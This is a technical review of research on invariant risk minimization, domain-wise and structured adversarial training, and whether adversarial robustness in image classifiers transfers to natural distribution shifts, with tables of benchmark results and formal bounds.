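Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed data with two sets of features. One set has the same relation to the label in every environment. The other set, which they call environmental features, has a relation to the label that changes between environments. If the model is linear, IRM finds the invariant predictor only when there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, some combination of environmental features happens to have the same relation to the label in every training environment. A classifier that uses this combination satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower loss than the invariant one. Photographs could easily have hundreds of environmental features, while the usual benchmarks have four or six environments.

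For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the ideal one on nearly all the training data and behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor everywhere else. Its IRMv1 penalty shrinks exponentially with the number of environmental features, so the objective barely penalises it. If the test environment is far from the training ones and its correlations are strongly reversed, the predictor gets almost everything wrong. The same results hold for V-REx and similar methods. This proves that such a predictor exists, and actual training might not find it, though nothing in the objective steers training away from it.

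Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that invariant risk minimization can fail even when there are plenty of environments. They reduced the coloured digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. In their example, shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The table gives the squared loss of three predictors, where a model that always outputs zero would score 0.50.

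| | Training, colour right 80% | Training, colour right 75% | Test, colour right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with unlimited $\lambda$ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ordinary training does. Its penalty measures only whether the outputs are too large or too small overall. The bad predictor is too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree, and the two errors cancel exactly. They also cancel in the test environment, so the penalty there is zero even though the loss has more than doubled. Adding training environments doesn't help if colour predicts the label correctly more than 72% of the time in each.

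When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on real coloured digits with these proportions, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training. They also found that the exact constraint is very sensitive to sampling noise. In an example with three environments, shifting the proportions by half a percentage point or less made the solution a model that always outputs zero.

### A controlled comparison with ordinary training

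In the original experiment on coloured digits, IRM reached 66.9% accuracy in the test environment, and ordinary training reached 17.1%. The best possible model that ignores colour would get 75%. But Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by their results in the test environment. This can't be done in real use, because labelled data from the future environment isn't available.

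In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, compared training methods along with the rules for choosing their settings. Their testbed, DomainBed, had seven datasets and nine training methods, and held out each environment in turn for testing. For every method they tried 20 random combinations of settings and picked the best by three different rules, including one that uses only data from the training environments and one that uses the test environment. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. They concluded that ordinary training (ERM), carefully implemented with modern networks and data augmentation, did as well as or better than the best existing methods.

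On the same testbed, *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) later reported averages over five datasets of 63.3% for ERM and 61.6% for IRM, with settings chosen on the training environments. Most of the gap comes from one large dataset, DomainNet, and the averages over the other four differ by less than half a point. On the coloured digits, IRM's large advantage disappears when settings are chosen this way. Xin and colleagues report 51.5% for ERM, 52.0% for IRM and 51.8% for V-REx, averaged over the three environments.

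*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that such results may arise because adding a penalty to the loss can leave the model worse even on its training data. It proposes minimising the penalty only among models that have already converged on the ordinary loss. On the coloured digits, however, ignoring colour unavoidably lowers training accuracy from 85% to 75%.

### One perturbation for a whole environment

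Xin and colleagues noticed that IRMv1 and adversarial training both add a squared or plain gradient to the ordinary loss. For small changes, adversarial training adds the average size of the input gradient over individual examples. IRMv1 first averages the loss over an environment and then takes a gradient. To bring the two closer, Xin and colleagues proposed domain-wise adversarial training (DAT), in which all images from one environment receive the same perturbation $\delta_e$:

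$$\min_f\;\sum_e\;\max_{\|\delta_e\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_e}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta_e),y)\big]$$

Each training step works as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images from environment $e$.
2. Move the stored perturbation $\delta_e$ one step in the direction that raises the batch's average loss.
3. If $\delta_e$ is now longer than $\epsilon$, shrink it to that length.
4. Add $\delta_e$ to every image in the batch and update the model's weights on the results.

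The perturbation carries over from one batch to the next, so it gradually adapts to the environment as a whole. Larger batches, which represent the environment better, tended to give higher test accuracy.

For small $\epsilon$, the same linear approximation as in ordinary adversarial training turns the DAT objective into the usual loss plus a penalty. The two penalties differ in the order of two operations:

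$$\text{per image: } \epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x\ell\| \qquad\qquad \text{per environment: } \epsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}\,\nabla_x\ell\big\|$$

If brightening a certain pixel raises the loss on one image and lowers it equally on another, per-image training penalises both sensitivities, but in DAT they cancel. DAT penalises only the sensitivities shared by the images in an environment.

### How close the link to IRM is

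The formal result, Proposition 3.1 of Xin and colleagues, concerns two-class problems with the logistic loss. The proof treats the network as piecewise linear, so that near any input $x$ its output is $f(x)=a_x\cdot x+b_x$. Write $L_x=(1-\sigma(y f(x)))\,y\,a_x$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. This is the input gradient of the loss with its sign reversed. The penalties in one environment are then

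$$\text{IRMv1: } \big|\mathbb{E}[L_x\cdot x+\tilde b_x]\big|^2 \qquad\qquad \text{DAT: } \big\|\mathbb{E}[L_x]\big\|$$

where $\tilde b_x$ collects the terms that come from $b_x$. So the IRMv1 penalty is the square of a reweighted DAT penalty, in which the weight on each example's gradient is the example itself, plus the extra term.

The match is closest when an environment contains a single image and the only permitted perturbations are $+\epsilon x$ and $-\epsilon x$, which make the image slightly brighter or darker. The squared penalty from the attack then equals the IRMv1 penalty times $\epsilon^2$, apart from the constants $b_x$. This is because IRMv1 measures the effect of slightly scaling the output. In a piecewise-linear network without these constants, such as a ReLU network without biases, scaling the input slightly scales the output by the same factor.

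With more than one image, the reweighting means that a model can have a zero IRMv1 penalty without a zero DAT penalty, or the reverse. For two one-pixel images with values 1 and 2, ignoring the constants, loss gradients of 0.2 and −0.1 give a weighted sum of zero, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero but the DAT penalty is not. If the gradients are 0.1 and −0.1, the DAT penalty is zero but the IRMv1 penalty is not.

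The coloured digits show how much the two penalties can differ. For the model that predicts from colour with 85% confidence, more red raises the loss on one class and lowers it on the other. If the classes are equally common and the model treats them symmetrically, these effects cancel, and the approximate DAT penalty on colour is zero. The IRMv1 penalty is 0.0075 in each environment. The algebra in Proposition 3.1 is correct, but it doesn't imply that DAT will remove the features that IRM removes. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves presented IRM as different in important ways from earlier adversarial objectives, because it is meant to find the mechanism behind the data.

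### Results on four datasets

Xin and colleagues tested DAT on two datasets with mainly correlation shift and two with mainly diversity shift. The correlation-shift datasets are the coloured digits and NICO, which contains photographs of objects in different contexts, such as cats on grass. The diversity-shift datasets are PACS, which combines photographs with paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife pictures from different camera locations. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

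| Training | Coloured digits | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.5 | 72.1 | 81.5 | 42.6 |
| Adversarial, one perturbation per image | 57.9 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 42.6 |
| Adversarial, one perturbation for all data | 58.7 | 69.1 | 80.7 | 41.9 |
| DAT, one perturbation per environment | 68.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 | 42.7 |
| IRM | 70.2 | 73.3 | 81.1 | 42.0 |

DAT has a clear advantage only on the coloured digits. On NICO it leads ERM by half a point, but the margin of error is more than a point and a half. On the last two datasets, all five methods score within about a point of each other.

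The gain on the digits seems to depend on which images share a perturbation, not just on its size. DAT could use much larger perturbations than per-image training, because its search for the best $\epsilon$ extended to a Euclidean length of 100 instead of 10. A coloured digit with every value at full brightness has a length of about 40, so these perturbations could go far beyond the range where the linear approximation holds. But training with one perturbation for all the data had the same search range as DAT and gained nothing. Xin and colleagues also trained a separate model on each environment and let the models vote, but this scored 58.2% and didn't reproduce the gain.

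The 68.4% is an average over three test environments, with settings chosen on the test environment. In the environment with reversed colours, DAT scored 47.5% and ERM 30.0%, so both did worse than guessing. When Xin and colleagues chose the settings on the training environments instead, DAT averaged 52.1% and ERM 52.0%, and both scored about 10% on the reversed colours. DAT can apparently produce a model that relies less on colour, but the training data provide no basis for choosing it over one that relies heavily on colour.

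Xin and colleagues argue that a shared perturbation captures the background that an environment's images have in common, and so teaches the model to ignore it. Their direct test gave weak support. They trained on images whose backgrounds matched the object's class and tested on images with random backgrounds, where DAT scored 72.6% and ERM 71.9%. On NICO, the best results came from perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 0.1. Spread evenly over the 150,000 numbers in an image, that is about a fifteenth of one brightness step per number. It is hard to see how such a small change could represent a background such as a lawn.

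### Perturbations with a simpler structure

In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that per-image adversarial training with fixed settings improved average accuracy on four photographic datasets by only 0.1 points over ERM, and reduced accuracy on NICO from 70.7% to 68.2%. Accuracy also fell sharply when they made the per-image perturbations larger, but held up when all images in an environment shared a single perturbation. They reasoned that backgrounds such as grass or snow consist of repeating patterns, which a low-rank matrix can describe, and that perturbations should have the same structure.

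The method has two versions, MAT and LDAT. MAT gives each environment a weighted mixture of 5 to 20 perturbations and learns the weights together with the perturbations. LDAT uses one perturbation per environment and writes it as a product $\delta=AB$ of two thin matrices. For a 224×224 image and an inner dimension of 10, this product has 4,480 free parameters per colour channel instead of about 50,000.

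With settings tuned for each method, average scores across the four photographic datasets were 72.9% for ERM, 72.7% for per-image adversarial training, 73.3% for LDAT and 73.9% for MAT. The gains from LDAT and MAT are small, but they come from real photographs. On the coloured digits, where settings were chosen on the test environment, ERM scored 28.1%, LDAT 52.5% and MAT 65.4%, with a margin of error of 8 points for MAT.

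Wang and colleagues also report that LDAT's accuracy on the digits falls to 24.9%, 19.0% and 10.3% as the inner dimension grows to 200, 500 and 1,000, which they take as evidence for simple structure. But a digit image is 28 pixels on a side, so the rank of its perturbation can't exceed 28. The set of possible perturbations is therefore the same at all three inner dimensions, and the further drop must come from the search for $A$ and $B$.

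Their theoretical argument has a similar gap. Under ordinary training, a linear classifier's reliance on a spurious feature has a lower bound that rises as the spurious correlation strengthens. Wang and colleagues prove that with shared perturbations, under certain conditions, this bound need not rise. That removes one guarantee of failure, but the model could still rely heavily on the feature, because a lower bound doesn't limit how large the reliance can be.

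## The argument that robustness carries over to other shifts

Most hopes that adversarial training will help on shifted data rest on the idea that a model which keeps its answer under deliberate changes will also keep it under accidental ones, such as fog or a new camera. This is a simpler idea than shared perturbations.

### Four premises

Let $x$ be an input from the training distribution and $x'$ its shifted counterpart, such as the same cow photographed in fog. The argument has four premises:

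1. Training has made the model's output constant over the perturbation set, on new inputs as well as on the training inputs.
2. The change from $x$ to $x'$ stays within the perturbation set, or the learned invariance reaches further than the set.
3. The right answer is the same for $x'$ as for $x$.
4. The model's answer on $x$ was right.

If $f$ is the model and $y(x)$ the right answer, then

$$f(x') = f(x) = y(x) = y(x')$$

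The first equality follows from premises 1 and 2, the second from premise 4, and the last from premise 3. The model's error rate on shifted data is at most the sum of the shares of inputs on which each premise fails.

The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under attack in Li and colleagues' comparison misclassified 6.8% of clean test images, and the attack caused it to misclassify another 22.5%. Unless the attack missed some possible errors, the model will classify at least 70.7% of the images correctly under any shift that changes no pixel value by more than 8/255 and keeps the same labels. Fog and blur change pixels by far more than that, so the guarantee does not cover them.

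The first premise holds only with enough training data and a strong enough attack, because the training objective only controls the output near the training inputs. Attacks on images that were not used in training test this premise directly. The equivalent test for language models uses requests that were not in the training data.

The third premise depends on how people choose the perturbation set. A limit of 8/255 is safe for photographs, but larger sets can contain changes that alter the right answer. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial training, describes strong attacks on a robust digit classifier by Mądry and colleagues. Some delete part of the loop of a 9, turning it into a 7 or a 4. A model that kept answering "9" would then be wrong. Researchers studying excessive invariance look for this kind of failure.

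The fourth premise requires high clean accuracy, which adversarial training usually lowers. Clean accuracy matters even more in consistency training, where the model's own answer to the clean prompt is the target. If that answer is wrong, the model learns to give it for every version of the prompt.

The second premise is the most disputed. Natural shifts rarely stay within a perturbation set, so the argument usually depends on the learned invariance extending beyond that set.

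### Fragile features

One reason to expect a longer reach comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse, and that ordinary networks rely on them. For labels $y=\pm1$, they call a feature $\phi$, which is any function from images to numbers, *useful* if it correlates with the label:

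$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,\phi(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is *robustly useful* if some correlation remains after the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust.

Ilyas and colleagues supported this account by building new training sets. For the first, they recorded the activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network for each training image. They then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations, and gave it the label of the original. The new images should therefore contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. A network trained on them in the ordinary way classified normal test images well and resisted attacks to some degree. When they repeated the procedure with the activations of an ordinary network,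 the network trained on the resulting images had good accuracy but almost no robustness.

The second experiment isolated the fragile features. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class, altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. The target was random in one version and followed a fixed rule in the other, so that, for example, every dog was labelled "frog". Nearly all the labels look wrong to a person. The researchers then trained new networks on these data and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels.

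| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, the network got 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images right. If it had learned the visible shapes in its training data, it would have called the dogs in the test set frogs, so it must have learned from the small perturbations.

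On this account, adversarial training acts as a prior over features because it stops the model from using fragile ones. If fog, a new camera or a change of medium also destroys the fragile features, a model that never relied on them should lose less accuracy on shifted data. But the experiments only support the first part of this reasoning. The test images came from the same distribution as the original training images, and the fragile features worked well on them, so the experiments did not test whether these features fail under natural shifts.

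### The replies

The online journal Distill invited comments on the paper. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters reproduced the experiment with altered labels. In another comment, Hendrycks and Gilmer treat fragile features as a special case of the superficial correlations that make models fail under distribution shift. If they are right, the second premise is more plausible, but only for correlations that are also fragile.

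Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the data with random targets, where guessing would give 10%, so some robust information had leaked. It reached only 6.8% on the data with the fixed rule, so this objection does not undermine the fixed-rule result.

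The other, Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing useful. Nakkiran searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained in the same way from different random starts, still gave the right answer. With changes limited to 8/255, these attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time but carried over to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment. A network trained on PGD examples classified 23.7% of normal test images correctly, while one trained on his examples classified only 2.5% correctly.

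Nakkiran also built a dataset of all-black and all-white images with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A deep network that had fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost all test images after a change of 0.01. Memorising the wrong labels made the network fragile, since the data contained no fragile feature to exploit.

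In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that adversarial examples can also come from such bugs and said they had never meant to exclude this, but argued that fixing the bugs would not be enough. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) later adopted the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit blind spots of one set of weights. This matters for the second premise because a model can become more robust by losing such blind spots without changing the features it relies on. There would then be little reason to expect better accuracy on sketches or unfamiliar backgrounds.

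Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, also question how useful the fragile features are. They trained networks on the robust and non-robust datasets using four methods, three of which, such as filling in hidden parts of an image, need no labels. They then measured how accurately a linear classifier performed using each network's learned features, relative to a network trained by the same method on normal images. On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79% of the normal accuracy under every method, while the non-robust features kept as little as 31%. This supports the idea that fragile features are shortcuts, which a model can give up without losing much real knowledge of the objects. But they also found that ordinary training on the robust dataset gave little protection against a stronger set of attacks, which weakens the evidence from Ilyas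 and colleagues' first experiment.

There is still no agreed explanation of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that a major cause may be superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. They found that changing the amount of superposition in small models changed the models' robustness. Adversarial training changed the amount of superposition both in these models and in ResNet18, a standard image classifier. If superposition is the main cause, adversarial training mostly changes how a network stores its features, and it is less clear how it affects which features the network uses.

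The most direct evidence that robustness extends beyond the changes used in training comes from an experiment with people. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo trained classifiers against changes of Euclidean length 1, 3 or 10, then attacked them with changes of up to 30. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. The attacks that changed the classifiers' answers also changed the answers of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of length 30 had no effect on people. Even at three times the largest training limit, the classifiers were sensitive to some of the same changes as people. This fits the hope, described by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, that robust models have internal representations closer to human intuition. A commenter on the essay objected that adversarial training may only patch symptoms by making a model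 rely less on particular features. The experiment can't rule this out for natural shifts, because it tested only attacks and random changes.

### A guarantee for small shifts

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, took a more formal approach and proved a bound on the loss on shifted data. They measure the size of a shift with the Wasserstein distance between the old distribution $P$ and the new one $Q$:

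$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim\pi}\,\|u-v\|_p^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here $\pi$ is a way of pairing inputs $u$ from $P$ with inputs $v$ from $Q$, and the infimum is the least movement over all pairings. As $p$ grows without limit, the distance becomes $W_\infty$, the furthest that any input has to move under the best pairing. The length of a move is the largest change to any pixel value. Brightening every pixel of every image by 4/255 gives a $W_\infty$ of at most 4/255.

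Suppose that the worst change of size up to $2r$ alters the loss on the $n$ training inputs by at most $\epsilon$ on average. Write $R_P$ for the expected loss on a distribution $P$, $P_0$ for the training distribution and $R_n$ for the average loss on the training inputs. Then, with probability at least $1-\theta$, for every $r_0\le r$,

$$\Big|\sup_{W_\infty(P_0,P)\le r_0} R_P - R_n\Big| \;\le\; \epsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2D/r^2+1}\log 2 + 2\log(1/\theta)}{n}}$$

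In this formula, $M$ is the largest possible loss, $d$ is the number of values in an input, and $D$ is the largest distance between two inputs, measured as the sum of absolute differences.

All four premises appear in the theorem. A small $\epsilon$ means the loss is nearly constant around the training inputs, and the square-root term accounts for the step to new inputs. The radius $r$ limits the size of the shift. The theorem assumes that the label distribution for a given input stays the same. It bounds only the gap between shifted loss and training loss, so the model must already do well on the training data for the shifted loss to be guaranteed low.

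The square-root term is far too large for the bound to be useful on real images. For CIFAR-10, $d$ is 3,072, and $D$ is also 3,072 if the data can range from all-black to all-white images. With a shift of 4/255, the exponent is about 25 million. For the bound to fall below the largest possible loss, $n$ would need to be about 95 million digits long, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but it can't certify an actual image classifier.

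A second version limits the average shift, measured by $W_2$, and requires the model to withstand changes of size $2r/\epsilon$. For $\epsilon=0.1$, that is twenty times the average shift. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds become vacuous for large shifts, such as the shift to ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons and other renditions of the objects in ImageNet.

Their experiments went beyond what the theorem covers. On artificially damaged CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training raised average accuracy but lowered it for fog and contrast. They also trained BERT, an early language model, against small changes to the vectors that represent words. When BERT was trained on short film reviews by experts and tested on long reviews by ordinary viewers, adversarial training raised accuracy from 90.1% to 91.5% compared with standard training. When the task was to judge whether one sentence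 follows from another, with training on telephone conversations and testing on face-to-face ones, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 83.6%. In a third task, rating how similar two sentences are, the results on new sources were mixed. The gains suggest that invariance to small changes can extend somewhat beyond the kinds of changes used in training, but they are small.

### A background that flips

The linear example with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones shows how the learned invariance can also fail. Suppose that the strong feature is the background of a photograph and the weak ones are details of the animal. At test time the background flips, so that cows stand on sand and camels on grass, and the strong feature changes from 1 to −1. The ordinary model's margin is then

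$$1\times(-1) + 100\times(0.1\times 0.1) = 0$$

The details of the animal exactly cancel the misleading background. A model that has dropped the weak features and kept a weight of 1 on the background has a margin of −1, so it is confidently wrong. If the weight is 1.41, as in the original example, the margin is −1.41.

Adversarial training helps if the weak features flip instead.

| Weights | Training data | Strong feature flips | Weak features flip |
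|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak features | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong feature only | 1 | −1 | 1 |

When the background flips, three of the premises still hold: the model's answer is constant under attack, the animal is the same, and the answer on the clean photograph was right. Only the second premise fails, because the flip changes the background feature by 2, twenty times the attack limit of 0.1.

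### Why an attacker can make spurious features attractive

In this example, adversarial training keeps the spurious feature because it is large. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) showed that adversarial training can also make a model use spurious features that it would otherwise ignore. The paper studied linear regression, with a model that predicts a number $Y$ from normally distributed features. Only the core features determine $Y$, but the spurious features correlate with the core ones. With enough data, ordinary training gives the spurious features no weight.

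For an attacker who can make changes of size $\epsilon$, they proved that the expected squared error of a model with weights $\theta$ is

$$L(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

where $\sigma_\theta$ is the typical size of the error without an attack, $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ and $c_2=1-c_1^2\approx0.36$. The model thus trades accuracy on clean inputs against the size of its weights, and the measure of that size, $\|\theta\|_q$, depends on how the attacker is limited. If $p$ is the norm that limits the attack, then $1/p+1/q=1$.

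Suppose, for example, that a model has one core feature and one spurious feature, and that the two always have the same value in training. The first two rows of the table give the penalty $\|\theta\|_q$ for weights that make identical predictions on such data. In the last row, the spurious feature is three times as large as the core feature, so a weight of one third on the spurious feature is enough to make the same predictions.

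| Weight on core, spurious | Limit on each change | Limit on Euclidean length | Limit on sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If the limit applies to the Euclidean length or to the sum of the changes, spreading the weight over both features lowers the penalty, because the attacker has to divide one budget between them. If the limit applies to each change separately, as with 8/255 per pixel value, the attacker can alter the spurious feature without altering the core one any less, so spreading the weight doesn't lower the penalty. Using the spurious feature then helps only when it is larger than the core one, because the same change does less damage to a larger feature.

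Moayeri and colleagues confirmed this pattern by computing the best weights for two core and three spurious features that were imperfectly correlated. Under the first two kinds of limit, the spurious features' share of the squared weights grew with the attacker's budget. With a limit on each change, that share stayed near zero until they scaled up the spurious features. When they then broke the correlations, models that used all the features lost more accuracy than models that used only the core ones.

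The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. This is roughly true of an animal and its background, but not of a spurious colour on the animal itself. The theory also describes the ideal outcome of training with unlimited data, whereas real networks learn from finite samples.

### Backgrounds in real photographs

To see whether deep networks behave in the same way, Moayeri and colleagues compared twenty adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with two ordinary ones. Ten of the twenty were trained on perturbations with a limited Euclidean length, and ten on perturbations with a limited change to each pixel. Each group of ten covered five perturbation strengths and two network sizes.

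One test used ImageNet-9, a set of pictures of objects pasted onto new backgrounds. The researchers measured how much accuracy fell when the background came from a random class rather than the object's own. Nine of the ten networks with the Euclidean limit lost more percentage points than the ordinary ones, but only five of the ten with the per-pixel limit did. For another test, the researchers retrained only the last layer of each network on Waterbirds, in which 95% of the training pictures show land birds on land and water birds on water. The accuracy gap between birds on typical backgrounds and birds on atypical ones was larger than in the ordinary networks for all ten networks with the Euclidean limit and six of the ten with the per-pixel limit.

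The results for the Euclidean limit are consistent and agree with the theory. For the per-pixel limit, five or six networks out of ten is weak evidence of any general effect. The largest contrast in the study also needs caution. On ImageNet-9, one network lost 18.9% of its accuracy with random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart. But that network was trained at the strongest Euclidean setting and scored only 56.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where its counterpart scored 75.8%.

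Moayeri and colleagues also added noise either to the object or to the rest of the picture. As the Euclidean limit grew, noise on the object mattered less relative to noise elsewhere. With the per-pixel limit, this happened on a dataset with ten broad classes but not on one with the full thousand. They suggest that backgrounds differ less between a thousand fine-grained classes, so a smaller change is enough to make one background resemble another. This would fit the theory's condition on the size of the spurious feature, though they did not measure that size.

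Moayeri and colleagues also compared accuracy on two kinds of shifted photographs. On photographs with blur, noise and similar damage, which affects object and background alike, adversarially trained networks kept about the same fraction of their clean accuracy as ordinary networks. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual places and positions, they kept a smaller fraction than ordinary networks did. The researchers attribute this difference to ObjectNet breaking the usual correlations between objects and backgrounds. However, ObjectNet also changes the angle and rotation of the objects, so the backgrounds may not explain the whole loss.

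In their last experiment, they reversed the question and tested whether a spurious feature can make a model more robust. They tinted most CIFAR-10 images in five of the classes red and most images in the other five green, then trained networks normally. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times the usual attack limit of 8/255. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. High accuracy under attack can therefore come partly from a feature that would mislead the model on other images.

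### When the effect goes the other way

Adversarial training does not always increase reliance on spurious features, even in simple models. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied classification with one core and one spurious feature, each forming two overlapping clusters. They varied how often the spurious feature matched the label and how far apart each feature's clusters were relative to their spread. To simplify the mathematics, they trained a linear classifier on clean data, used it to compute one perturbation for each example, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed examples. They tested both classifiers on data in which the spurious feature carried no information about the label.

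Perturbations limited in Euclidean length gave no reliable improvement. When the limit applied to the size of each change instead, the result depended on the data. If the spurious feature matched the label only moderately often, the second classifier usually did better than the first. If it matched almost always, the second classifier did better when the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one, and worse when the spurious feature was easier to separate. Full adversarial training, with new perturbations at every step, produced the same pattern.

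These results come from artificial data with two features and very small perturbations. As in the flipped-background example, the outcome depends on which feature stands out more clearly. Wang and colleagues point out that separability is hard to measure in real data. Someone with a set of photographs can often estimate how many cows stand on grass, but has no easy way to tell whether grass is more separable than the shape of a cow. They therefore can't use the theory to predict whether adversarial training will help or harm.

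## Accuracy of adversarially trained image models on shifted data

Theory can't predict whether adversarial training will help on a given set of photographs, so researchers have tested it. Most direct comparisons with ordinary training date from 2019 to 2021. They show gains on some kinds of damaged images, especially small images. On new photographs, the loss of clean accuracy usually outweighs any benefit.

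CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, the standard tests with damaged images, apply each of 15 artificial corruptions to ordinary test images at five levels of severity. The corruptions are noise, blur, simulated weather such as snow and fog, and digital changes such as lower contrast or JPEG compression.

### Errors in noise and the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, gave a reason to expect gains on noisy images. Suppose a linear classifier gets an image right, and the image lies at a Euclidean distance $d$ from the decision boundary. Now add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and this part also has standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier is wrong when it exceeds $d$, which happens with probability $\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma)$,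 where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If noise with $\sigma=0.1$ causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far. A small error rate in heavy noise therefore implies that an attacker can succeed with a tiny change.

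The formula assumes a linear boundary, but neural networks have curved ones, so Ford and colleagues tested it by experiment. For each image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the results were close to the linear prediction. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increased both the distance to the nearest error and the amount of noise the network could tolerate.

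The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a stricter link between a classifier's error rate on noisy images and their distance from the nearest error, and it holds for any classifier. If a classifier mislabels a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a median distance of 0.5 with $\sigma=0.1$, a network can misclassify at most about one noisy copy in 3.5 million, so it can only become robust around noisy images by making almost no mistakes on them.

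The theorem doesn't cover a network that is robust only around clean images. The digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues resists attacks on clean digits, but its accuracy in strong noise is 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network thresholding pixel values, which cancels small changes but not large ones.

### Gains on noise and losses on fog

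On CIFAR-10-C, Ford and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 80.9% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network and 76.3% for an ordinary one. But the adversarially trained network was much less accurate on some corruptions. In the most severe fog, its accuracy was 44.2%, compared with 76.6% for the ordinary network, and with the most severe loss of contrast it was 55.3%, compared with 85.7%.

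Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, made a similar comparison that also included AutoAugment, which alters training images with a learned mixture of image-processing operations. They removed its brightness and contrast operations because the test includes those changes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| CIFAR-10 images | Ordinary | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
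|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 87 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 83 | 78 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 76 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 80 | 85 |
| Brightness | 95 | 87 | 96 |
| Contrast | 82 | 77 | 95 |
| Fog | 90 | 73 | 95 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77 | 81 | 86 |

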